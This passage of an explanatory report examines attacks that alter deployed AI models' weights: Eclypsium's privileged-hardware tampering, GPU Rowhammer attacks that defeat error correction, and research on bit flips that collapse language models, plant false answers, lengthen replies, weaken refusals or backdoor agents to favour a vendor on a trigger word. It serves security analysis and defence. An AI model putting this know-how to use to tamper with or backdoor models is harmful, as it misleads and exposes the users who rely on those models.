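On 29 October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium published an attack on the running copy of the model, the last part of this path. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the attack as joint work with Nvidia, whose equipment Eclypsium used. CNN reported it first, in Lyngaas's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (2026), and most of the public discussion follows that article.

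The researchers altered the weights of a model remotely and raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, the tampered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said that the attack took under a minute and that users would notice nothing, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. That minute can hardly include breaking into the server or working out which weights to change, so it is probably the time needed to carry out an attack that is already prepared. The two answers show that such an edit is possible, but not how often it works or how much else it changes.

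Kalaycı (2026) explains in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish account of the research, that the attacker must already have access to one of two auxiliary computers in the server, and that certain protections must be switched off. One is the data processing unit (DPU), a programmable network card with its own processor. An attacker who controls it can read and change code and data in the server's memory. The other is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators manage the machine remotely. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, identifies the host machine itself, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target.

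Eclypsium's main point is that even if an operator checks the model file before loading it, a privileged component "can alter that state after the normal verification steps have completed" (Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026). Eclypsium calls the result an integrity gap between the file the operator checked and the model producing answers. This is the limitation in the last two rows of the table, and it applies whether the attacker comes in through a DPU, a driver or a Python package.

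Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. This is compatible with Eclypsium's findings, since Eclypsium's attack assumes that such protections are off. By Kalaycı's account, Eclypsium holds that the value of security controls depends on how operators configure and use them. The disagreement is therefore about how many AI servers run with the protections missing or badly configured, and neither company's argument includes a figure.

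There is some evidence that attackers could realistically get into a BMC, which is the easier half of the question. In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from several large manufacturers. Its scans found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. Many of these machines probably have nothing to do with AI, and an attacker can't necessarily take over an exposed controller.

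Nvidia also pointed to a new security platform. This is probably Sentry, which NVIDIA (2026) had introduced eight days earlier to monitor AI agents and contain threats from an isolated layer of hardware. Nvidia illustrates Sentry with a picture of BlueField, its line of DPUs. If Sentry runs on a DPU, malicious software on the host can't easily switch it off, but its protection depends on the security of the same type of component that Eclypsium assumed an attacker had taken over.

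Two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and considered them credible and worth taking seriously. Their review supports the findings but is not a replication. Eclypsium also briefed the US National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

Eclypsium and Nvidia both have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure* advertises a platform for checking the GPUs, servers and management controllers in AI data centres, exactly the parts that the research calls into question. Nvidia sells both the hardware and the protections. These interests are a reason for caution about how urgent either company makes the problem sound, but they don't make the technical claim doubtful, since a device that can write to memory can write to the weights stored there.

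### When the attacker already controls the machine

An obvious objection to this scenario is that an attacker with this much access doesn't need to edit the weights. They can read customers' prompts, rewrite answers before customers receive them, copy files or shut the service down. Compared with these, finding the right few numbers among billions seems like a lot of work for an uncertain result.

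Eclypsium's answer is partly that weight edits are hard to see. The firm says its attack is not visible to traditional security controls, and Stojaczyk and Tinoco argue that tools built to watch the main processor miss changes in GPU memory. (Stealthium sells a sensor that traces each GPU operation back to the code that launched it.) Editing the weights also lets an attacker delete their software and leave while the model goes on giving the altered answers. A program that rewrites answers has to keep running, so a defender may find it. The break-in may still leave traces, which the weight edit does not hide.

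Persistence is a limited argument, because an edit to the file on disk survives restarts but an edit in memory is lost at the next clean load. An edit in memory is therefore less durable than ordinary malicious software. Eclypsium's post *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* warns of a lasting backdoor in the BMC's firmware, the software built into the controller, that could control everything running on an Nvidia server, including language models. In that case the persistence comes from the firmware, which could repeat a weight edit after every restart but could equally do anything else the attacker wanted.

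The best reason for an attacker to edit the weights is that the change can take effect selectively, especially when the model's output is then used on other systems. Geller quotes an example from Eclypsium's report in which a subtle change biases a model towards unsafe programming choices, such as weaker checks on security certificates or a dangerous software package. The customer then runs that code on its own computers, which the attacker never entered. A program that altered answers in transit could attempt the same thing, but it would have to recognise a suitable moment and write something that fits the surrounding code, both of which an edited model does as it generates text.

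This argument applies to any tampering with the model, and editing weights is only one way to do it. Eclypsium's report lists system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) and adapters (small sets of extra weights) among the things a privileged component could alter. A hidden sentence in the system prompt might produce much the same bias with far less research. But anyone who looks at the prompt can read that sentence, while nobody can tell what a changed weight is for by looking at it. For an attacker with full control of the host, editing weights therefore makes sense mainly when staying hidden for a long time is worth the extra effort. That fits an intelligence service better than a criminal gang after quick money. Eclypsium names state actors, including China, Russia and the United States, as the likely users of such methods.

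The objection is much weaker where the attacker controls the weights and little else. Someone who uploads an altered model to a public hub has no access to the machines that will run it, so they can influence it only through the weights. The same is true of a cloud customer who can disturb a neighbour's GPU memory but can't log in to the neighbour's server. The barrier between GPU memory and the server is weaker than it was, however. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) described researchers who started from memory faults on a workstation GPU and gained full control of the host, which would have given them easier options than editing weights.

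### Whether it has happened

As of early December 2026, no attacker is publicly known to have covertly edited the weights of a model in real use to change particular answers. The known examples are demonstrations by researchers and security companies, including PoisonGPT, an altered model that researchers uploaded to a public hub in 2023, and work by Eclypsium and Stealthium.

In August 2026 Nvidia patched a serious flaw in NemoClaw, a piece of its software for AI agents, after researchers used the flaw to reach a model server and persistently alter the model's behaviour. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) calls this model poisoning, but the researchers may not have changed the weights. A model server also stores settings and standing instructions, and changing those can alter behaviour persistently too. The attack was another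 demonstration, with no reported victims.

The lack of known cases is reassuring only if someone would have noticed an attack. A crude attack that turned a popular chatbot's output into gibberish would be obvious within minutes, although the operator might blame faulty hardware and reload the model, which would destroy the evidence. A subtle edit would be much harder to recognise, because language models also make mistakes without tampering. Kalaycı mentions one such mistake, an intelligence report prepared with AI in the spring of 2026 that could have led the US Navy to stop a Chinese ship. An investigator who starts from one bad forecast or one piece of bad medical advice has no reason to suspect the weights, and can confirm a suspicion only if someone has preserved both the altered copy and a trusted one to compare it with.

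The absence of cases is better evidence of what attackers usually do than of what they could do. Criminals who break into servers can make money from stolen data, extortion or the computing power itself, all without understanding neural networks. Their habits could change as companies let models write more code and take more actions on their own, because an attacker who biases such a model gains its permissions.

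## Bit flips in GPU memory and the limits of error correction

Someone who can run an ordinary program on the same GPU as a model may be able to use a method called Rowhammer to change the model's weights without permission to write to them. Researchers had used Rowhammer against host memory for a decade before anyone showed, in 2025, that it also works on a separate graphics card.

### How reading one row changes another

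Both host memory and GPU memory are usually DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh each row of cells by reading it and writing it back, at least once every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory found on many graphics cards. Opening a row to read it also disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. One read does no harm, but if a program opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that its bit is read incorrectly. The next refresh then writes the wrong value back.

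Memory protection doesn't prevent this, because the hardware checks only that each access falls within the program's own memory, and all of the attacker's accesses do. The victim's data changes because it lies next to the attacker's on the chip.

The problem has grown as manufacturers have packed smaller cells closer together. Hu, Brown and colleagues report in *GDDRHammer* that a flip takes about 139,000 activations in the older DDR3 memory, 10,000 in DDR4 and as few as 4,800 in a low-power type. Manufacturers responded with a circuit that detects rows opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early, but all the GPU attacks described below got past it.

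An attacker can flip only weak memory cells, which are scattered across the chip and differ from card to card. Each weak cell tends to flip in one direction only. The attacker has to find the weak cells on the particular card and then get the victim's data stored in them.

### GPUHammer and the image classifiers

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) at the University of Toronto gave the first demonstration on a separate GPU in *GPUHammer*. They tested an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. With error correction off, they found eight bit flips across four of the card's memory banks, the blocks that make up a memory chip.

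They then used four of these flips on five image classifiers with float16 weights. This format has five exponent bits, so flipping the highest from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.015625 becomes 1,024, which is far less extreme than the result of the same flip in bfloat16 but still enormous for a weight. Two of the four flips hit that bit and the other two hit the mantissa. For one flip of each kind, the table shows the percentage of images that each model labelled correctly.

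| Image classifier | Before | After one exponent flip | After one mantissa flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66 | 0.10 | 56.64 |
| VGG16 | 72.22 | 0.08 | 72.20 |
| ResNet50 | 80.26 | 0.08 | 80.24 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20 | 0.08 | 77.20 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92 | 0.04 | 69.84 |

After the exponent flip, all five models did no better than guessing. Each result is the worst of 50 attempts, each on a different weight, but after only eight attempts the models had already lost over 99% of their accuracy on average. Lin and colleagues did not have to know which weights mattered, which fits the earlier finding that an exponent flip does damage almost anywhere.

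None of the five models was a language model, though news about the attack often refers simply to "AI models". The experiment tested only whether a flip could ruin a model. A few flips at positions the attacker didn't choose would be a poor way to make a model give one specific wrong answer.

### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

In April 2026 three groups published stronger attacks, all on cards with error correction turned off. Hu and colleagues surveyed 25 high-end Nvidia cards and found that nearly all the A6000s among them were vulnerable, so the problem was not unique to the card in the first experiment. Their attack gave an ordinary user's program access to all of the host's memory. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that a second attack, GeForge, had a similar result and caused 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and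 202 on an A6000.

Both of these attacks needed the host's IOMMU to be off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of host memory an attached device can reach. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took over the host with the IOMMU on. They also copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory. In another test, they altered a piece of the compiled code that image classifiers run on the GPU, which cut accuracy from as much as 80% to zero without changing any weights.

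These attacks flipped bits in the tables that record which program may use which memory, instead of in the weights, as earlier attacks did. An attacker who controls those tables can write any values directly to the weights, as many times as they like. Error correction does not prevent this, because the memory system computes new check bits for whatever a program writes.

### How error correction works, and how it fails

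GPUs with GDDR6 memory can use a code that corrects one flipped bit in a group and detects two. A small version of such a code protects four data bits, say 1011. Put them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a word, and keep positions 1, 2 and 4 for check bits. Now write down in binary the number of every position that holds a 1. The check bits must be chosen so that each column of this list contains an even number of 1s. The data puts 1s in positions 3, 6 and 7, so the check bits have to add a 1 in position 2:

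010 (position 2)
011 (position 3)
110 (position 6)
111 (position 7)

An eighth bit makes the total number of 1s in the word even. The total is already four, so that bit is 0.

| Positions that flip | Columns that become odd | Total number of 1s | What the hardware does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101, which is 5 | odd | flips position 5 back |
| 5 and 6 | 011, which is 3 | even | reports an error it can't correct |
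| 1, 3 and 5 | 111, which is 7 | odd | flips position 7, which was correct |

After one flip, the columns with odd parity give the position of the error. Two flips leave the total even, which a single flip cannot do, so the hardware can detect the error but not locate it. Three flips produce the same pattern as one flip at a different position, so the hardware changes a fourth bit and records a successful repair. The data is now 0110 instead of 1011, and it passes every check.

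Nvidia does not publish the error-correcting code its cards use. In 2026 the Toronto researchers inferred from a card's behaviour under attack that each byte of check bits protects 16 bytes of data, enough for eight bfloat16 weights. But eight check bits can protect at most 120 data bits if the code corrects every single flip and detects every double flip, and 16 bytes is 128 bits. Either the layout differs slightly from what they inferred or a few double flips go undetected.

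### GPUThor

That inference comes from *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which in August disclosed the first Rowhammer attack to succeed on a GPU with error correction on. The team first tested four workstation cards with error correction off, spending 24 hours on each of four memory banks per card.

| Card | Flips found | Flips per gigabyte | 16-byte groups with two flips | With three flips |
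|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure of 23,500 times more flips compares the new attack on an A5000 with the first attack on an A6000. When Lin and colleagues ran both attacks on each card, the new one produced 143 times as many flips on the A5000 and 2,602 times as many on the A6000. These increases are still large, and they matter for error correction.

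If n flips land at random among N groups, about n²/(2N) groups will contain two flips and about n³/(6N²) will contain three. The four A6000 banks hold about 33.5 million groups, so 57,247 flips should produce about 49 double flips, close to the 53 the researchers found. The older attack produced 22 flips in four banks of the same card, and the chance of any two sharing a group was about 7 in a million. Ten times as many flips produce about a hundred times as many double flips and a thousand times as many triple flips. Error correction was therefore a sound defence against the attacks of 2025, but stopped being one when the number of flips rose.

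The researchers could turn on error correction only for the A6000, because the company that rented them the other three cards didn't offer the option. They tested four memory banks for about a day each and recorded 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one silent corruption. In August, The Hacker News had reported 11 detected errors and one silent corruption from a day of testing on a single bank. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) incorrectly reports that 387 double flips occurred with error correction on; they came from the tests with it off.

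If flips were scattered at random, the formula predicts only 0.03 triple flips for the A6000, so even one silent corruption is more than expected. The researchers may have been lucky, or weak cells may cluster, as they do in other memory. *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) found that some chips would need a code able to correct four errors per 64-bit word, even at a rate of one flip per million bits. At that rate, randomly scattered flips would almost never put so many errors in one word.

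### What this means for a model's weights

A detected error on the A6000 is easy to notice because it stops every program and leaves the card unusable until someone resets it. The server then has to load the weights again, so a corrupted weight doesn't survive. Under attack, these errors occurred about once an hour. Lin and colleagues estimate that a card under attack would be out of service for roughly five and a half hours a day, and their own card flagged itself as defective within 18 hours.

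After a detected error, however, programs on the card kept running for up to 10 milliseconds, which the researchers showed was long enough to take over a host whose IOMMU was off. With the silent corruption, they could take over the host even with the IOMMU on. They also describe a slower way to find weak spots that takes about four days and doesn't trigger detected errors, so an absence of crashes doesn't prove that nobody is attacking.

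Using silent corruption to change a chosen weight is far harder. Three weak cells must be in the same group and flip in the right directions. The error-correcting code, not the attacker, determines which fourth bit changes, and the chosen weight must be stored at that location. The researchers found one such place in four banks. An A6000 has 384 banks, so searching all of them at the same pace would take over a year and might find a hundred places. That count is extrapolated from a single event and could easily be several times too low or many times too high.

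Hitting a random group is also unlikely to help an attacker. If the four altered bits fall at random among eight bfloat16 weights, the chance that at least one is a highest exponent bit is about 23%, and the model is then probably ruined. Otherwise, the change will usually be too small to notice. Planting one falsehood in a language model can take dozens of chosen flips, each of which would need its own suitable location. With error correction on, an attacker is therefore unlikely to edit a model this way, and would do better to use one flip to take over the machine and then write the edit normally.

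### Data-centre cards

The largest models mostly run on data-centre cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips on top of each other. No one has publicly shown a Rowhammer flip on such a card. The first Toronto experiment found none on an A100. The GPUThor tests found none on an A30, which also uses HBM, or on several other cards, including the A10, the L4, the L40 and the consumer RTX 4090. The researchers tested only one gigabyte of memory on each of these cards, using methods developed on other cards, so the results don't show that the cards are immune.

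Bits in HBM chips do flip in laboratory tests. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite tests with specialised equipment in which flips began at around 20,000 activations, compared with 12,300 on the A6000. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023) found flips in an older generation, HBM2, that a single-correct, double-detect code could neither correct nor detect. It concluded that relying on error correction of any kind as the only protection against Rowhammer would be very expensive. Those researchers had direct access to the chips, without a GPU limiting what their programs could do.

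The A100 and later data-centre cards with HBM3 correct errors inside the memory chip by default, although this also hides single flips from anyone looking for them. NVIDIA's documentation describes error containment, which confines a memory error to the program it affects, and a way to take faulty memory pages out of use while the card is running. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits a card so that each user has separate memory channels, while confidential computing assigns the whole card to one virtual machine. Either arrangement keeps an attacker's data out of the victim's memory banks, which prevents this kind of tampering by another user.

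The Next Web reported that the takeover could still work on A100 servers. The paper claims only that three bit flips in one group could also get past error correction on the A100, which uses the same class of code, if someone managed to produce them.

### What error correction costs, and what Nvidia advises

On GDDR6 cards, the check bits take up ordinary memory, so turning on error correction reduces usable capacity by 6.25%, or 3 gigabytes on an A6000. It also slowed machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10% in the first Toronto study. Error correction is therefore off by default on these cards. Two cloud companies that the GPUBreach researchers checked were renting out A6000 and A4000 cards without it.

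Nvidia's main advice in a July 2025 notice was to turn on error correction. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the notice covered workstation and data-centre products from several generations. Nvidia updated its advice in August 2026 with Security Notice 5873. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, operators should still turn on error correction, but they should also turn on the IOMMU and verify that it is isolating devices, review who shares each GPU, and watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. Nvidia recommends data-centre products where more assurance is needed. OSG adds that error correction is not a complete defence by itself and that a driver update won't fix the underlying problem.

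This advice is reasonable, and for most operators of GDDR6 cards the first step, turning on error correction, helps the most. In the A6000 tests with error correction off, only 53 groups had more than one flip, so the code would have corrected over 99% of the flips. Giving each customer a separate card prevents attacks by other customers on the same card, but it makes rented GPU time more expensive and doesn't protect against untrusted code that customers run on their own cards.

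A lasting fix needs new hardware. Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error-correcting codes, or memory that counts how often each row is opened and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip.

### When memory fails by accident

Even without an attacker, radiation and faulty cells flip bits in any large group of machines. Engineers developed error correction for these accidental flips. It works well on them because they are usually so rare and spread out that, by the scatter formula, three almost never fall in the same group of bits.

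Faulty processors can also silently corrupt data in large fleets, and memory error correction can't catch these errors. Google and Facebook both reported in 2021 that a small fraction of their processors occasionally computed wrong results without signalling an error. If a faulty processor writes a wrong number, the memory stores it with matching check bits. Operators therefore have a reason to check weights in memory with software even if they don't expect an attack.

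Accidental bit flips hit weights at random. On a GPU without error correction, about one in 16 hits the highest exponent bit of a bfloat16 weight and may turn the model's output into nonsense, while most of the others have no visible effect. If a single server suddenly produces gibberish, a hardware fault is therefore a more likely cause than an intruder. If a model answers normally except on one subject, a random flip is very unlikely to be the cause, though the model may have learned something false in training rather than been tampered with.

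The card's error counts can help distinguish a worn memory cell from an attack. A worn cell tends to produce repeated errors in one place, whereas the attack on the A6000 produced up to 1,500 different flips an hour. Lin and colleagues warn that the card's counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. An operator therefore has to record the count often, along with who was using the card at the time.

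## What bit-flip experiments on language models have shown

Liu and Chen found that a model with 8-bit weights usually keeps working after many thousands of random flips, so most bit-flip research on language models concerns deliberately chosen flips. Researchers mostly choose them in a similar way. They start with a copy of the weights, rank the weights by how much changing each one would probably matter, and test a shortlist of flips to find those that come closest to the effect they want. They then run the altered model through standard tests.

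The first attacks aimed to ruin a model's output. *AttentionBreaker* (Das and colleagues, 2024) did this with a few bit flips, and *SBFA* did it with one. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tried to make answers wrong while keeping the text readable. *TFL* changed the answers to particular questions, *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) made replies run on to the length limit, and *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* steered shopping agents towards a chosen vendor. Some work also reports that bit flips can weaken a model's refusals.

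| Intended effect | Models tested | Bits flipped | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 7, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights | 1 | Accuracy on a four-choice exam fell from 53–77% to zero |
| Fluent wrong answers | 5, with 3 to 32 billion | 50 or 100 | Accuracy on school maths fell from 58–95% to 0–12% |
| False answers to chosen questions | 3, with 8 to 14 billion | 3 to 14 | Each model gave the planted answer to both questions |
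| Runaway length | 10, with 1.5 to 16 billion | 1 to 4 | 90–100% of replies reached the limit of 2,048 tokens |
| An agent's choice of vendor | 6, with 3 to 13 billion | up to 50 | Agents chose the planted vendor in 93–99% of cases when the customer used the trigger word |

As far as the papers show, all of these results came from flipping bits in software, which means changing the numbers in a loaded model. Only *TFL* also describes flips in real memory chips.

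### Collapse

According to Xu and colleagues, AttentionBreaker needed three bit flips to cut the accuracy of an 8-bit Llama-3-8B from 67% to zero on MMLU, a four-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Perplexity rose from 12.6 to about 470,000. Xu and colleagues ran the method themselves on five models, with at least 50 flips in each, and every model produced gibberish.

*SBFA* reached the same result with one flip while keeping the altered weight within the range of values already in its layer. A scan for absurdly large weights would therefore miss it, and this kind of collapse doesn't depend on an exponent flip that produces a number like 10^36. In 8-bit models, when only the integers could be altered, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests, and the other three took three to seven flips. These figures are the best of three runs, with 100 questions per evaluation.

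An accuracy of zero on a four-choice exam is well below the 25% expected from guessing. The scoring required the model's output to match the correct answer exactly, so the altered models had probably stopped giving recognisable answers. On a different four-choice test, about school science, the same flips reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79% to 32% and Qwen3-8B's from 83% to 41%. The software behind that test normally compares the probabilities that a model gives to the four answers, without asking it to write one, so the models seem to have kept a little knowledge that they could no longer express.

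Each model had more than one fatal bit. In the bfloat16 versions, between 8 and 53 of the 100 shortlisted bits were each enough, when flipped, to push the MMLU score below chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, many of these bits were in one early feed-forward matrix, similar to those where Yu and colleagues found super weights. When the researchers left that matrix out of the search, they still found 18 fatal bits elsewhere.

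### Fluent answers that are wrong

An attack that makes a model output gibberish is obvious within minutes, so Xu and colleagues looked for flips that lower accuracy without raising perplexity much. Fifty flips in an 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 66% to 8%. Its perplexity rose from about 20 to 60, compared with 550,000 after the same number of flips by AttentionBreaker. Asked for the world's tallest mountain, the altered model named Mauna Kea in Hawaii instead of Everest, which a user could easily take for an ordinary mistake.

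Other answers were less convincing. When asked for the boiling point of water, the model replied that it was looking for a simple answer and hoped for something like 0.7C. The evidence for fluency comes mainly from another language model, GPT-4o, which scored the text's naturalness from 0 to 100. On the maths problems, Llama's score fell only from 66 to 63 (the paper's text gives 61). But GPT-4o had instructions to be as generous as possible and to ignore coherence. Scores of 60 to 80 were for text that might be meaningless but in which a reader could make out some words or phrases. A 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model's naturalness score fell from 91 to 61.

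The study shows that an attacker can avoid obvious gibberish, but it is weaker evidence that users would suspect nothing. An operator who asked the model a dozen maths problems with known answers would very likely see the drop.

### False answers to chosen questions

*TFL* targeted two questions, about the first president of the United States and the world's highest mountain. It planted the false answers John Adams or William Henry Harrison, depending on the model, and Mount Chimborazo. Qwen3-8B needed three or four bit flips to give both false answers, the 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model needed seven, and Llama-3.1-8B needed 13 or 14.

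Plausible falsehoods took far fewer flips than absurd ones. When the attack targeted only the president question, one flip made Qwen3-8B answer Harrison, but it took eight to make it answer "Sakiko", a Japanese first name. The reported losses imply that, before the attack, the model gave the tokens of Harrison's name an average probability of about 1 in 1,800, compared with about 1 in 5 million for Sakiko. This helps to explain the difference, because an edit has to change the model much less if the false answer is more likely to begin with. Planting two absurd answers at once took 32 flips and also harmed performance on other tasks more.

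The damage done by the plausible answers is harder to judge because the main results don't include scores for the unaltered models. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, the three altered 8-bit models scored 36%, 48% and 52%. The same models scored 61%, 68% and 71% after 50 flips from a different bit-flip attack, which the researchers ran for comparison. Xu and colleagues measured 71% to 75% for the unaltered versions. The two papers may have run the test differently, but the planted answers appear to have reduced the number of general-knowledge questions these models answered correctly by between a quarter and a half. Reading and maths were mostly less affected.

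That is a large side effect for an attack meant to leave answers to unrelated questions unchanged. It could still go unnoticed for a while, since users expect language models to get some facts wrong. The study tested only two target questions, which is too few to estimate how often the attack would work for other facts.

### Replies that run to the limit

A language model ends its reply by producing a special end token. The flips that Yan and colleagues chose lower the model's score for that token and leave its scores for all the others unchanged. If two ordinary tokens i and j have scores l_i and l_j, the ratio of their probabilities is

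P(i) / P(j) = e^(l_i − l_j)

The end token's score doesn't appear in this formula, so the relative probabilities of ordinary words stay the same at each step. Suppose the model assigns a 50% probability to ending its reply, 30% to "and" and 20% to "but". Suppressing the end token almost completely raises "and" to about 60% and "but" to about 40%. The sentence remains grammatical, but the model continues past the point where the reply was complete.

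In Llama-3-8B, flipping one bit raised the average reply from 260 tokens to 2,048, because the replies to all 100 test prompts ran to the limit. At the 2025 price the paper quotes for OpenAI's o3 model, $40 per million output tokens, the cost of an average reply would rise from about 1 cent to 8 cents. A malicious prompt can also make a model produce overlong replies, but the attacker pays for them. A weight edit lengthens other people's replies, which raises the bills of customers charged by the token or keeps the operator's machines busy generating useless text.

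The paper calls the attack stealthy because the text remains readable and has few grammatical errors. However, the altered models often repeated the same sentences until they reached the length limit. Users would soon complain, and an operator who logs reply lengths would see nearly all replies stop at the same length. The effect is also weaker when the model picks its words more randomly. At the highest randomness setting the researchers tried, the share of Llama-3-8B's replies that reached the limit fell from 100% to 71%.

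### Agents that favour a vendor or a tool

Changing what an agent does can be more useful to an attacker than changing what a chatbot writes, because other software acts on the agent's output. In *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents*, the flips created a backdoor that tied an everyday word such as "sneakers" to a vendor such as Adidas. Customers could trigger it unknowingly by using the word in an ordinary request. When they did, the agents chose the planted vendor at least 93% of the time. For requests without the word, the agents gave the same result as before the flips 90% to 100% of the time.

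The attack was much less reliable when the trigger appeared only in material the agent gathered along the way, such as a list of products. Success ranged from 22% to 94% depending on the model, and up to a quarter of the inputs without a trigger also led to a different result. The researchers attribute the lower reliability to the length of these inputs, which can be more than seven times as long as the customer's request, so one word has less influence. The six success rates in this test are all multiples of one-eighteenth, which suggests very small test sets. If each model faced only 18 triggered cases, 22% and 39% differ by three cases.

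A separate experiment tried to make agents call a particular outside tool when several could do the same job. This worked in 67% to 100% of cases, and the final answer stayed the same at least 90% of the time. A customer who checked only the answer would usually not notice that the agent had sent their business, and perhaps their data, to a company the attacker preferred.

### How much the attacker has to know

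All the attacks in the table assume white-box access, and the attack on agents also assumes that the attacker knows the agent's workflow. Two other methods reportedly need less.

Galil and colleagues call their method data-free because the attacker needs no real text to run through the model. This removes only a small obstacle to attacking an open model, since public text is easy to find. The attacker still needs the weights, and getting them is the main obstacle when the model is closed.

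*Invisible Hands* makes the bolder claim that an attacker doesn't need the victim's weights. In its main scenario, a hospital runs a private model with a publicly known architecture. The attacker takes a public model with the same architecture, uses public data to find bits that damage it when flipped, and then flips the bits at the same positions in the hospital's model. This is grey-box access, because the attacker still has the full weights of a related model.

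In six models with 7 to 13 billion weights, between 1 and 24 bit flips raised perplexity above 100 and reduced accuracy on multiple-choice tests to nearly the level of guessing. A single flip raised the perplexity of a 4-bit Llama-2-7B from 14 to 665. Using some of the test questions, the researchers could also push three models towards answering "C", with success rates of 90% to 100%. Flips found with one set of questions also damaged performance on others, so an attacker would not need to know what the hospital uses its model for. The scenario also depends on the flips carrying over to a model with different weights, which is harder to show.

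### Single flips compared

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues tested both claims while comparing five ways of choosing which bits to flip. Two of the methods come from Galil and colleagues, and one of these runs random inputs through the model. The others come from *Invisible Hands*, AttentionBreaker and the 2019 attack on image classifiers by Rakin, He and Fan. For each method, the researchers flipped the 64 highest-ranked bits in each of three models one at a time, restoring the model after each flip. They made all 960 flips in software, on 8-bit integers.

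The first number in each table cell is how many of the 64 flips raised perplexity from between 8 and 14 to at least 100. The second is how many cut MMLU accuracy by at least half.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free, no inputs | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Data-free, random inputs | 8 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 12 |
| Grey-box method | 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| AttentionBreaker's | 64 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 62 / 62 |
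| Rakin and colleagues' | 2 / 0 | 4 / 3 | 37 / 44 |

Judged by accuracy, AttentionBreaker's bits ruined Mistral-7B and barely harmed Llama-2-7B, mostly because the two models started at different accuracies. Llama-2-7B answered 47% of the questions correctly before any flip, so dropping to the 25% expected from guessing removes 47% of its accuracy, just short of the threshold of half. Mistral-7B started at 64%, so dropping to 25% removes 61%. Perplexity has no such limit, and by that measure Llama-2-7B was damaged slightly more, with 61 flips raising its perplexity above 1,000, compared with 48 for Mistral-7B. In Llama-2-7B, 60 of the 64 flips also left the most likely next token outside the four permitted letters for at least 90% of the questions.

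Gemma-2-2B was much harder to damage. Four of the five methods found no harmful bits among their top 64, and the method from 2019 found four harmful bits. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may have less extreme activations, but they didn't test this. The idea has some support from Owen and colleagues, who zeroed the massive activations of a larger Gemma 2 model and found that its perplexity hardly changed. Gemma-3-12B, from the next generation, was also the hardest model to break in *SBFA*'s 8-bit tests, although one flip still ruined its bfloat16 version.

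The comparison shows that the rankings alone are often poor. For most combinations of method and model, an attacker who took a bit from the top 64 without testing it would probably achieve nothing. The low counts don't refute the original papers, because an attacker needs only one good bit and most of these methods test their candidates before choosing one. Several also flip a few bits together, and Galil and colleagues got their most striking result on a language model by flipping two.

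Many of the harmful flips made a model give the same answer to different inputs. Wang and colleagues counted the cases in which a single string made up more than half of the model's answers. Flipping AttentionBreaker's bits caused this in 53 of 64 cases on Llama-2-7B and 32 of 64 on Mistral-7B. The string was often a line break or blank space, which an operator could easily spot.

However, a large drop in accuracy and a dominant answer didn't always occur together. In Llama-2-7B, at least 14 of the bits that Rakin and colleagues' method chose made one answer dominate, usually "A", but reduced the model's accuracy by less than a tenth. Someone who tracked only the test score could miss such a change. In Mistral-7B, at least 31 bits chosen by the same method halved accuracy without making any one answer dominate.

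### Flips that carry over to related models

Developers often build a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, by attaching an image-reading component to an existing language model and training the result further. Wang and colleagues took nine vision-language models, three built on each of their language models, and flipped the bits at the positions they had already chosen, without a new search. Since the further training may have changed the weights, this tests the kind of transfer that the hospital scenario depends on.

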